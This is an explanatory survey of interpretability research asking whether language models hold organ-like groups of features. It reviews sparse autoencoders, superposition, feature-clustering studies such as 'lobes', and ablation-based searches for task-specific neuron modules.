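# The search for organ-like groups of features in language models

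## The question, and why language models make it hard to answer

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Interpretability researchers study how the network gets from the text to the prediction. Most of their work so far concerns small parts, such as a single unit, a single direction, or a short chain of connections. Researchers don't yet know whether these parts combine into larger working structures in language models, as cells combine into a heart or a liver.

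In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) listed that question among the problems they hoped other researchers would take up. They ask whether language models contain any "macroscopic structure", such as families of features that work together in specialised roles, "like organs in biological organisms". In a footnote they add that image models do have such structure, but that they have not seen much evidence of it in language models. They suggest this may be because a language model can store features on top of one another. Features that do not occur together are the best candidates for this, so the overlap could hide specialised groups in particular.

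### Features that share neurons

Inside the model, each token has a vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (or feed-forward) part, which processes each position separately. The MLP's individual units are called neurons.

A feature is a direction in these activations that represents a recognisable property of the text, such as "this is Python code". When several features are present at once, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. In the simplest arrangement, every feature would have its own neuron, and some features do seem to. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, examined seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found neurons,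 mostly in the middle layers, that fire almost only on French text or almost only on code in the programming language Go. In the early layers, many neurons fire on a mix of unrelated phrases, and a phrase such as "social security" can be clearly detected only by adding up the activity of three of them.

The explanation is superposition, which means that the layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not quite perpendicular, activity in one can look like faint activity in another, an effect called interference. Rare features seldom interfere with each other, though, and a network can gain more from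 the extra features than it loses to the noise. A search for groups among the neurons of such a network therefore starts with units that each mix several meanings.

### Sparse autoencoders and Gemma Scope

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network whose purpose is to undo the mixing. It takes an activation vector x with n entries and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of M directions, where M is much larger than n. The encoder computes how much of each direction to use, and the decoder adds the directions up again:

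f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and training sets all four. The columns of D are the dictionary. In Gemma Scope the function σ is a "JumpReLU": it leaves an entry alone if the entry exceeds a learned threshold, and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the number of non-zero entries in f, weighted by the constant λ. In one series of SAEs for a 9-billion-parameter model, about 50 entries were active at each token, in dictionaries of 16,000 to 524,000 directions.

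Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the features that the model itself may use, and the two are not guaranteed to match. The loss also has no term for relations between directions. An SAE produces a flat list, and any grouping has to come from further analysis.

Gemma Scope greatly reduced the resources needed for such analyses. Google DeepMind released SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of two open language models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for selected layers of the 27B model. The main release had more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million learned features in total, many of which probably overlap. Training them took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and adds tools that span several layers.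 Its technical paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) repeats the organ question almost word for word, without the footnote.

By then, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team had "deprioritized" fundamental research on SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why. They had found that classifiers built on SAE features did worse than plain linear classifiers at recognising harmful requests of an unfamiliar kind. The team kept SAEs as one tool among others.

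### The precedent in image models

For the claim about image models, Lieberum and colleagues cite *Branch Specialization* (2021), in which Voss and colleagues asked whether a neural network has anything like a heart or a respiratory system. Their evidence comes from networks with branches, which are sequences of layers that temporarily exchange no information with the layers beside them. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has two branches in its first two layers because its designers split the work between two graphics processors. After training, detectors for black-and-white stripes and edges had clustered in one branch and detectors for colour in the other, although nobody had planned this.

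InceptionV1, a later image classifier, has four parallel branches in most of its layers. In one layer, Voss and colleagues found all 30 curve-related features (curves, circles, spirals, S-shapes and so on) in a single branch, which holds only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. They put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 10²⁰, so luck is not a serious explanation even if they picked the category after looking at the neurons. Filter size is a more serious explanation, because this branch has larger filters than its neighbours and large filters may suit curves. But Voss and colleagues point out that the layer just before contains rather similar features, and its large-filter branch holds the colour-contrast detectors and no curves, a difference that filter size alone would not produce.

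They suggest, as an intuition, that a feedback loop in training causes the sorting. If the early part of a branch happens to contain a few curve fragments, the later part of that branch tends to develop features made from curves, because it can use those fragments but not the ones in other branches. Training then favors more curve fragments in the early part, so a small initial imbalance grows.

Branches may only make visible a grouping of features that is already there. This matters for language models, which lack explicit branches of this kind and would be a poor place to look for organs if the architecture produced them. The evidence comes from Voss and colleagues' analysis of layers without branches. They took the weights between the first two layers of an InceptionV1 network, ignored their signs, and applied singular value decomposition, a technique that extracts the main patterns in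 how units of one layer connect to units of the next. The strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, as AlexNet's branches do. The next strongest appeared to be the fineness of the visual detail. From this they predicted that a network with more branches would also sort by fineness, and a small network with four branches did seem to. This evidence covers only the first layers of image models. In AlexNet's later layers, the sorting is so faint that Voss and colleagues could not rule out that they were seeing patterns in noise.

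Other researchers looked for groups using only the weights, not what each neuron responds to. Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, divided small image classifiers into sets of neurons with strong connections inside each set and weak ones between sets. In their basic set-up, all ten networks trained on one set of images (Fashion-MNIST) divided more cleanly than every one of 320 randomly shuffled copies, but only one of ten did so for a harder set (CIFAR-10). They judged the networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, found a similar advantage over shuffled copies in large image classifiers.

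### Why the groups may be out of sight

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the practical reason for wanting structure larger than individual features. Researchers turned to features because the space of possible activations is far too big to understand point by point. But a large model may have so many features that nobody could read the list of them either. Researchers would then have to hope that the features are organised in some way that makes them intelligible, as the structure of a huge database does. Gemma Scope has 30 million learned features for three models of moderate size, so the worry seems realistic.

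Olah expects language models to contain structures like those in image models, and suspects that superposition has kept researchers from finding them. He labels the whole essay speculative, but the suspicion is based on an argument about which features can share space with little interference.

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two ways in which overlapping features A and B can interfere with each other. In alternating interference, only one feature is present, and the network has to filter out the faint signal, or echo, that it produces for the other. A threshold can do this, and a neuron's activation function works much like a threshold. In simultaneous interference, both features are present. This is much harder to handle, because the network has to produce the same output for a medium signal (A alone) and a high one (A plus the echo of B), while still treating a low one (the echo alone)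 as the absence of A. If A and B occur independently, each with a small probability p, then the rate of alternating interference and the benefit of storing the feature are both proportional to p, while the rate of simultaneous interference is proportional to p². Simultaneous interference is therefore negligible for rare features, and its rate is zero for features that never occur together.

The members of a single organ occur together, so they are poorly suited to sharing space with one another, but well suited to sharing it with the members of an organ for a different kind of text. We would therefore expect whole groups to overlap with other whole groups. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The two kinds of text rarely mix, and the residual stream already carries information about which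 kind the model is reading, so later layers can use this to separate the two meanings of each neuron. A researcher who examined these neurons one at a time would find that each represents two unrelated features, and would miss the two groups.

Something close to this happened in an experiment by Elhage and colleagues. They trained a tiny network to store 20 features in 10 dimensions. The features came in two sets of ten, and the members of a set were always present or absent together. After training, the ten directions within each set were nearly perpendicular to one another, so both sets occupied the same ten dimensions. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce this arrangement, but it isn't evidence that language models contain organs. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much carries over from toy networks to real ones.

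Features that fire together need not lie close together in activation space. In the network just described, they pointed in quite different directions. But when Elhage and colleagues stored three pairs of co-firing features in two dimensions, which left too little room for right angles, the members of each pair ended up side by side. Closeness is therefore an unreliable guide to co-firing, and neither is enough to show whether the features do any job together.

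### Four tests for an organ

The comparison with organs is loose, but it has testable consequences. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) starts from an idealised modular network, in which the overall task needs every sub-task, a single group of neurons carries out each sub-task, and no group carries out more than one. Together, this ideal and the biology of organs suggest four tests.

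1. The members belong together on a stated measure. Firing in the same text, closeness in activation space and strength of connection are all possible measures, and a group that scores well on one may score badly on another. In each case the comparison is with random groups. The curve branch passes easily. The "lobes" of Li and colleagues, clusters of features that tend to fire in the same documents, are a proposal about co-firing.

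2. The members act jointly. Heart cells pump blood because they contract in concert, and no single cell pumps any. The equivalent for features is an effect on the model's output that depends on their combination. Co-firing is weak evidence for this, since a document about football could set off fifty features without any of them contributing to a common result.

3. Damage to the group is specific. Ablation, which means removing or replacing the activity of chosen features or neurons, should harm the group's supposed job and spare the rest. When Gurnee and colleagues set a single French neuron to zero in their smallest model, the model's prediction error on French text rose by 8%, with other text almost unaffected; in the largest model, one neuron made a difference of only 0.2%. Larger models may thus need ablations of whole groups, and those need a control. Hod and colleagues removed clusters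 of neurons from image classifiers and compared the damage with that from random sets of the same size in the same layer. Unusually important clusters were commoner than chance would predict, but the average cluster did not always matter more than a random set.

4. The group recurs across prompts and models. A heart is a kind of organ because nearly every vertebrate has one, and a cluster that appears in one model on one collection of text could be an accident of either. AlexNet's division between colour and black and white does well here: Voss and colleagues report that it returns when one retrains the network, when one splits the early layers of other architectures in two, and when the training images come from a different collection. For curves they had seen similar branches elsewhere, but had studied only the one in InceptionV1 with any care.

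## Grouping features and neurons that fire together

One way to look for organs is to record which features fire in the same stretches of text and sort them into groups. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2025) did this with one of the Gemma Scope SAEs and called the groups "lobes". In a brain, neurons with related functions tend to sit near one another. Li and colleagues asked whether, similarly, features that tend to fire together have directions that lie close together in activation space.

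### Finding the lobes

Li and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B and an SAE with about 16,000 features for the residual stream at layer 12, near the middle of the network. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text, through the model, using at most 1,024 tokens of each and cutting these into blocks of 256. Two features co-fired if both exceeded a strength of 1 somewhere in the same block, even if they did so a hundred tokens apart. A high count is therefore evidence that two features turn up in the same kind of passage, but only weak evidence that they act on the same token.

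Next, they converted the counts for each pair of features into an affinity score and applied spectral clustering. This standard method treats the features as a network whose links are weighted by affinity, and cuts it into a chosen number of groups so that few strong links run between groups. The method does not use the features' directions.

Li and colleagues tried five affinity scores. The phi coefficient, which gave the best match with the features' directions, is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables. Let n₁₁ be the number of blocks in which both features fire, n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers in which only the first or only the second fires, and n₀₀ the number in which neither does. Then

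φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √[(n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀)]

The simple matching coefficient, another of the five, is the share of blocks in which the two features agree, whether both fire or neither does. Suppose that, out of 1,000 blocks, one feature fires in 50 and another in 60:

| | Both fire | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Phi | Simple matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
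| Often together | 40 | 10 | 20 | 930 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Never together | 0 | 50 | 60 | 890 | −0.06 | 0.89 |

Independent features with these rates would fire together in about three blocks and have a phi close to 0. Simple matching gives a high score even to features that never fire together, because both are inactive in most blocks. Phi avoids this problem, but for features this rare it cannot fall below −0.06, so a pair that never fires together scores almost the same as an unrelated pair.

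When Li and colleagues asked for two lobes, the features split into roughly equal halves, one active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three lobes, the English half split into one lobe for short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, and another for scientific papers. To label the lobes, they ran 10,000 documents through the model, noted which lobe had the largest share of its features firing in each block of text, and tallied the results by document type. The lobe for code and mathematics appeared with all five affinity scores.

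They then compared the lobes with the features' directions in two ways. First, they clustered the features again by the similarity of their directions alone and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than with shuffled labels. Second, they trained a linear classifier to guess a feature's lobe from its direction. It beat classifiers trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

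These figures show that the directions are related to co-firing, but they don't measure how strongly. The standard deviation here measures how much the shuffled results vary, and with 16,000 features they hardly vary. For two groupings into equal halves, an agreement of only 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identity, would be more than 900 standard deviations above chance. Li and colleagues plot the size of the agreement and the accuracy of the classifier but don't state either in the text.

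They also searched at a smaller scale for "crystals", sets of four points such as man, woman, king and queen that form a parallelogram. Among SAE features they found mostly noise. In the model's own activations, the shapes became much clearer after they removed irrelevant directions, such as one for word length. At the larger "galaxy" scale, the cloud of features is much wider in some directions than in others. Ranked from widest to narrowest, the widths fall off as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers.

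### Are lobes organs?

Li and colleagues describe their analogies as playful, and the lobes fall short of being organs. The lobes' labels are types of document, which the method makes likely. The Pile mixes code, papers and chat logs, and a block of 256 tokens nearly always comes from only one of these. Features that fire on the same genre will therefore land in the same lobe whether or not the model combines them. The researcher also chooses the number of lobes, since spectral clustering returns as many groups as requested.

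The lobes also come from a single layer, whereas a group of features that does a job would presumably include some that are computed from others in earlier layers. Li and colleagues did not ablate any lobe. Of the four tests for an organ, the lobes pass the one for belonging together. They were almost certain to pass it on co-firing, because the clustering grouped features that fire together. Their closeness in activation space is the real finding, because the clustering did not guarantee it.

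### Why features that fire together lie close together

The finding is surprising if one takes the simple account of superposition literally. Overlap is most harmful between features that are active at once, so features that fire together should stay at right angles. But in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, such features lay side by side when space was short, and each pair merged into a single direction when space was tighter still. Features that never fired together pointed in opposite directions.

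In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), Mendel argues that the hypothesis leaves out something important about how features are arranged. Suppose we knew what every feature meant and when it fired, and built a copy of the activation space in which the same features pointed in random directions. Mendel expects the copy would contain much less information that a model could use. The best evidence is that the features for the days of the week lie on a circle in the right order, which a shortage of dimensions alone does not explain. Mendel leaves open whether the hypothesis should be extended or replaced. A later review of the post objects that the correlations between features already contain nearly all of this structure.

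Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show how correlations could produce it. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occur in each passage of a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they trained a small network to compress this list of yeses and noes into a few hundred dimensions and restore it. The features are the words themselves, so there is no doubt about what they are. The network restores word i as

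f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

Here fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, wᵢ is its direction, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The sum over the other words is the interference. If word j often accompanies word i, an overlap between their directions makes the presence of j evidence for i, so "December" helps to restore "Christmas". Interference can therefore be useful, whereas in the simple account it is noise. A negative bᵢ prevents false alarms when the evidence is weak. The network can barely restore "Beatles" when that word is the only input, but in 81% of the test passages that contain it, the surrounding words improve the result.

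Clusters of related words formed when Prieto and colleagues compressed the list to 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in language model training. Weight decay favors clusters because giving each of d words its own direction of length 1 requires squared weights that add up to about d, while describing the words through m shared dimensions requires only about m. This may also explain why the result differs from that of Elhage and colleagues' experiment, where the features in a set were active together but at unrelated strengths, so the value of one did little to predict the value of another.

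Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that the account comes from a much simpler network than a language model, and they cannot yet say in general when overlap helps and when the network filters it out. If the account is right, though, organs are not needed to explain why the features in Li and colleagues' lobes lie close together. It would be enough that certain features often occur together in text and that the network is under pressure to save space.

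Some geometry does come from the task a network learns. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using data in which no cities were correlated. The cities' vectors nevertheless formed a map. When the vectors kept only the components that encode the map, the network still got 93% of answers right, compared with 98% before. Without those components it got 22%, about the same as guessing among four quadrants. We would need similar evidence about a lobe before we could say that the model uses its layout.

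Part of the layout may come from the SAE itself. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) measure the interference between two features as the product of three quantities: the overlap of their directions, how often they co-fire, and how strongly they fire when they do. In an SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights and which has no added constants, training pushes the directions of co-firing features towards right angles. Gemma Scope's SAEs have separate encoders and added constants, which let more of the overlap remain. Two SAEs of different designs could therefore place the same co-firing features at different distances from each other.

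Features can also fire together without having similar directions. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) describes SAEs for two models of gene activity in single cells. The features form clear modules when grouped by co-firing, but their directions are almost perpendicular to one another, even within modules. Pairs within a module are closer than other pairs by only 0.075 standard deviations.

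Conversely, features may belong together yet seldom fire together. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature or colour, which a model may represent along a curved surface. An SAE can cover this surface with many features that each respond to one small region. Different features fire as the concept varies, so a search for co-firing features would miss the group. Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked for pairs that fire together unusually often or unusually rarely. They also found that similarity in the features' directions does not always reveal such a group on its own.

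### Would another SAE give the same map?

A map of features is only as reliable as the features on it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether SAEs find features in models that have learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers and trained SAEs on these models. A language model then described what each feature responds to, and they scored how well the description predicted the feature's activity. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores were about as good as those for the trained models.

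The features themselves differed, however. In the random models, most features responded to one or a few particular tokens in every layer, while in the trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. So an SAE on a trained model does capture some of what the model has learned, but the usual scores do not show this.

This matters for lobes because even a feature that fires on a single token fires more often in some kinds of document than in others. The token "def", for example, is much more common in Python code than in parliamentary debates. An SAE trained on a random model would therefore probably also produce a code lobe, at least when features are grouped by co-firing. It is harder to guess whether the features in that lobe would also lie close together. Li and colleagues compared their lobes with shuffled labels and random directions, but a random model would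 be a much stricter control.

Retraining an SAE on the same data can also change many of its features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. They matched the features of the two SAEs as closely as possible and counted a match as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. For Pythia 160M, 42% of the features were shared, compared with only 30% for a larger SAE trained on Llama 3 8B. The Gemma Scope SAEs can't be used to check which features recur across random seeds, because Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that they all started from the same seed.

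In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) studied the same layer of the same model as Li and colleagues, comparing SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well, but only 2% of its features had a close counterpart in the 500-million-token SAE. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that individual features are reproducible.

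Coarse maps may be more stable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Paulo and Belrose found a lower rate, but they used a different model and a larger SAE. Most features reappeared in either nearly all the other runs or almost none. The unstable features fired less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Masking them did little harm, even when the researchers masked four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

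The unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, as if each SAE had divided the same region differently. If lobes depend on regions rather than on individual features, they could persist across retraining. This is only limited evidence, because the region has an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space, and regions that large are bound to overlap a good deal. Building lobes from several retrained SAEs would directly test whether they divide the same documents in the same way.

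### Sorting every neuron into a module

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped neurons directly, without an SAE, across all layers at once. They ran 8,400 text samples through Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 1,200 samples from each of seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, general knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. For each neuron and sample, they averaged the size of the activation over all tokens. They then rescaled each neuron's values to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the samples.

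A module in this method is a set of neurons Uₖ together with a set of samples Sₖ. For a chosen number K of modules, the aim is to maximise

L = ξ × B, where B = K / Σₖ [1 / (|Uₖ||Sₖ|)]

The first factor, ξ, is the mean rescaled activation over all neuron-sample pairs that share a module. The balance score B is the harmonic mean of the modules' sizes, where a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of samples. Even one tiny module lowers B, which stops the method from putting nearly everything into a single module.

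Trying every possible division would take far too long, so the algorithm starts from a rough clustering and improves it in two alternating steps. It first holds the samples fixed and moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest L. It then holds the neurons fixed and does the same for the samples. It repeats both steps until nothing moves.

With ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, ξ was 0.70, so neurons were on average 0.70 standard deviations more active than usual on their own module's samples. For K-means, a simple clustering method, ξ was 0.64. Yu and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict a new sample's category from only the average activity of each module. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 71% using the K-means groups and about 14% for guessing. Large groups of neurons clearly respond differently to different kinds of text, but K-means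 captures most of this effect, and Yu and colleagues did not compare their modules with random groups.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the modules are "decoupled", but this result comes largely from their method. The method must put every neuron and every sample in exactly one module, and B favours modules of similar size, so it would return ten sizeable, non-overlapping modules even for a model that had no modules. They adopt the one-module rule as a simplification to capture each neuron's main function, but it is a strong assumption because each neuron may represent several unrelated features.

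They also point to a chart in which each module's neurons are active on its own samples and quiet on the rest. Some of that contrast comes from the rescaling, which makes each neuron's values average zero over all samples. If a neuron's values average above zero on its own module's samples, they must average below zero on the others.

To name the modules, Yu and colleagues gave a language model the samples that activated each one most. In their example with five modules, the model described them as instructions to adopt a persona, short direct queries, text in languages other than English, creative writing, and competitive programming problems. These are kinds of prompt, much as Li and colleagues' lobes correspond to kinds of document. The categories became finer with more modules. One of the 10 modules in a smaller set covered programming, while a set of 20 had separate modules for debugging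 and for software systems.

Because the method covers all layers, it also shows which layers each module's neurons are in. In the 3-billion-parameter model, neurons for direct queries were most common in layers 1 and 2, and neurons for programming were most common in layer 23. Yu and colleagues infer that simple functions need only the early layers. But they did not test this by switching off modules, and neurons can respond to a type of prompt without being needed to answer it.

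## Starting from what the model needs for a task

Several teams have started from a prediction that the model makes, rather than grouping neurons by their activity. They look for the neurons that the prediction depends on, then check whether those neurons form groups. If related tasks depend on the same neurons and unrelated tasks depend on different ones, the shared neurons are good candidates for an organ.

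### Attribution patching

Ablating a neuron shows directly whether the model's answer depends on it. But a large model has more than a million neurons, and each would need a separate run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once.

It needs two prompts that are nearly identical but have different correct continuations. "The keys on the table" calls for "are", while "The key on the table" calls for "is". The researcher runs the model on both and records the activation of every neuron. Let L be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". The same calculation that computes weight updates in training also gives the gradient of L for each neuron, which is the rate at which L would change if the neuron's activation rose slightly. The attribution of neuron i is

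aᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

where zᵢ is its activation on the first prompt and zᵢ′ its activation on the second.

In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the "keys" prompt and 0.5 on the "key" prompt, and its gradient is 0.4. Its attribution is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so if we ran the "keys" prompt with this neuron held at 0.5, we would expect L to fall by about 0.6. A second neuron might change by 3.0 but have a gradient of only 0.01, for an attribution of 0.03. Its activation differs more between plural and singular than the first neuron's, but the choice of verb hardly depends on it.

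The estimate assumes that L changes linearly with the activation. Real networks are not linear, so researchers still have to check the highest-scoring neurons by actually replacing their activations.

### Do different kinds of reasoning use different neurons?

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used this method to look for divisions like those in the human brain. They describe earlier results as mixed. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) borrowed a technique neuroscientists use to locate the brain's language areas. They found neurons that language tasks depend on, but their results for reasoning were less consistent. Hanna and colleagues (2026) found some separation between the mechanisms for grammar and word meaning and those for reasoning and knowledge, but they treated all reasoning as one category.

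Han and colleagues collected 46 tasks in four domains: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of prompts like the one about the keys. A physical pair asks whether a surface absorbs or reflects light, with charcoal in one version and a steel knife in the other. A social pair asks how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition. They used six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and kept only the pairs where the model got both versions right.

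For each task, the researchers selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attributions, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

They then tested the neurons by ablation. While the model worked on one task, they replaced the activations of another task's top neurons with those neurons' activations on the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

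| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

This is much stronger evidence of specialisation than co-firing, especially for language. For social reasoning, the ablation result points the same way but is not statistically significant. Formal reasoning also has a large influence on the headline averages, because it has so many tasks that it supplies about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. Some of these tasks are closely related, such as the same kind of addition in digits and in words. If each domain counted equally, the loss within domains would be about 19 points.

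The size of the losses also depends on the kind of ablation. Activations from the alternative prompt push the model towards the wrong answer, so they do more harm than removing information would. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to their average activity in one of the models, the loss within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the loss within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Other domains lost only about 0.6 points, so the damage was still specific. But the model evidently has other ways to do most physical reasoning, since it lost less than two points without its "physical reasoning neurons".

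The groups are also less separate than the word "modular" suggests. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons, so most of their important neurons differ. Tasks in different domains share only about 6%, but two random sets of this size would share 0.1%, so some neurons seem to matter for many kinds of task. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but Han and colleagues also think that the specialisation is concentrated in the neurons with the highest attributions.

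The neurons for the four domains are in the same middle and late layers, although language also has many in the early layers. If these are organs, they are mixed together, and none has a region of the network to itself.

Han and colleagues chose the domains in advance because brain imaging associates each with a different network, though many of the 46 tasks have not themselves been tested in a brain scanner. To check whether the model's neurons divide the same way, they sorted the tasks into four clusters by neuron overlap alone. The clusters' agreement with the chosen domains was 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers set the number of clusters, but the boundaries between them could easily have fallen elsewhere.

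The clusters might reflect wording, since physical problems mention objects and social problems mention people. To test this, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures. The best measure, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, reached an agreement of only 0.39. They also checked whether tasks in the same domain share more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. They do, but by only 0.14 standard deviations after controlling for sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the cruder measures. Some of the overlap may therefore come from what the prompts are about. However, controlling for sentence meaning could be too strict, because problems with similar meanings often require similar reasoning.

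As a further check, they ran all 46 tasks through GPT-2, a model with only 124 million parameters. It got both versions right in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs. Its neurons separated language from the other domains, but hardly separated formal, physical and social reasoning from each other. So the prompts alone do not produce the pattern in every model. The result is weaker evidence that the pattern comes from the ability to reason, because GPT-2 is also about 200 times smaller than the smallest of the other models and probably represents the meaning of the prompts less well. A large model that is weak in only one domain would make a better comparison.

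### Communities without predefined tasks

Any study that begins with a list of tasks can only find groups that correspond to the list. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, avoided this by starting from 10 million passages of ordinary text, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical sites. They ran these through Llama 3.1 8B and scored each neuron's influence on the most likely next token at the end of the passage:

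aᵢ = | hᵢ × ∂log p / ∂hᵢ |

Here hᵢ is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the token. There is no alternative prompt, so the score in effect compares the neuron's activity with zero.

For each passage, they recorded the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer but the last two. They linked two neurons if both were listed for the same passage much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They then divided the resulting large graph with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding densely linked groups. They did this at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons, which they call communities.

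A community then had to pass three tests on passages not used to find it. The tests use KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another and is 0 when the two are identical. Within a chosen set of layers, removing the community and removing nearly all the MLP neurons each had to change the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7). Keeping the community while removing the other neurons had to leave the prediction almost intact (at most 0.2). In the last two tests, a few neurons that score highly on more than a fifth of all passages stayed on.

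The clearest case is a community that favours words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Six of its neurons, spread over six layers, produce most of this effect. On 8,000 passages ending in "an", removing these six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while keeping only these six and four of the always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave 0.053. The community is also specific to this context, since 99.7% of the 20,339 passages on which the whole group passed the tests ended in "an".

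Shilov and colleagues then tried every combination of the six neurons. Removing any one of them made almost no difference, although the strongest alone produced most of the effect. They compare this to redundant voting. The neurons contribute to a common result, but they seem to make much the same contribution rather than different ones. In another community, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

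There are thousands of communities, including an eight-neuron community for addition and a nine-neuron community that chooses between "is" and "are" after "there". Most have much simpler functions. Of the 5,281 that a language model sorted by function, 42% completed common phrases such as "each other" and almost 20% suppressed particular words. Only 9% dealt with the vocabulary of a topic, and fewer than 4% with retrieval or computation. These communities are real functional groups, but they are far too small to be called macroscopic.

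They also account for a limited part of what the model does. Some community passed all three tests for at least one layer in 10.3% of the new passages, and for at least twelve layers in 3.3%. Even in those passages, the community explains only what those layers contribute. For comparison with random groups, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. In a smaller run, the shuffled groups covered 2.9% of passages, compared with 9.9% for the real communities.

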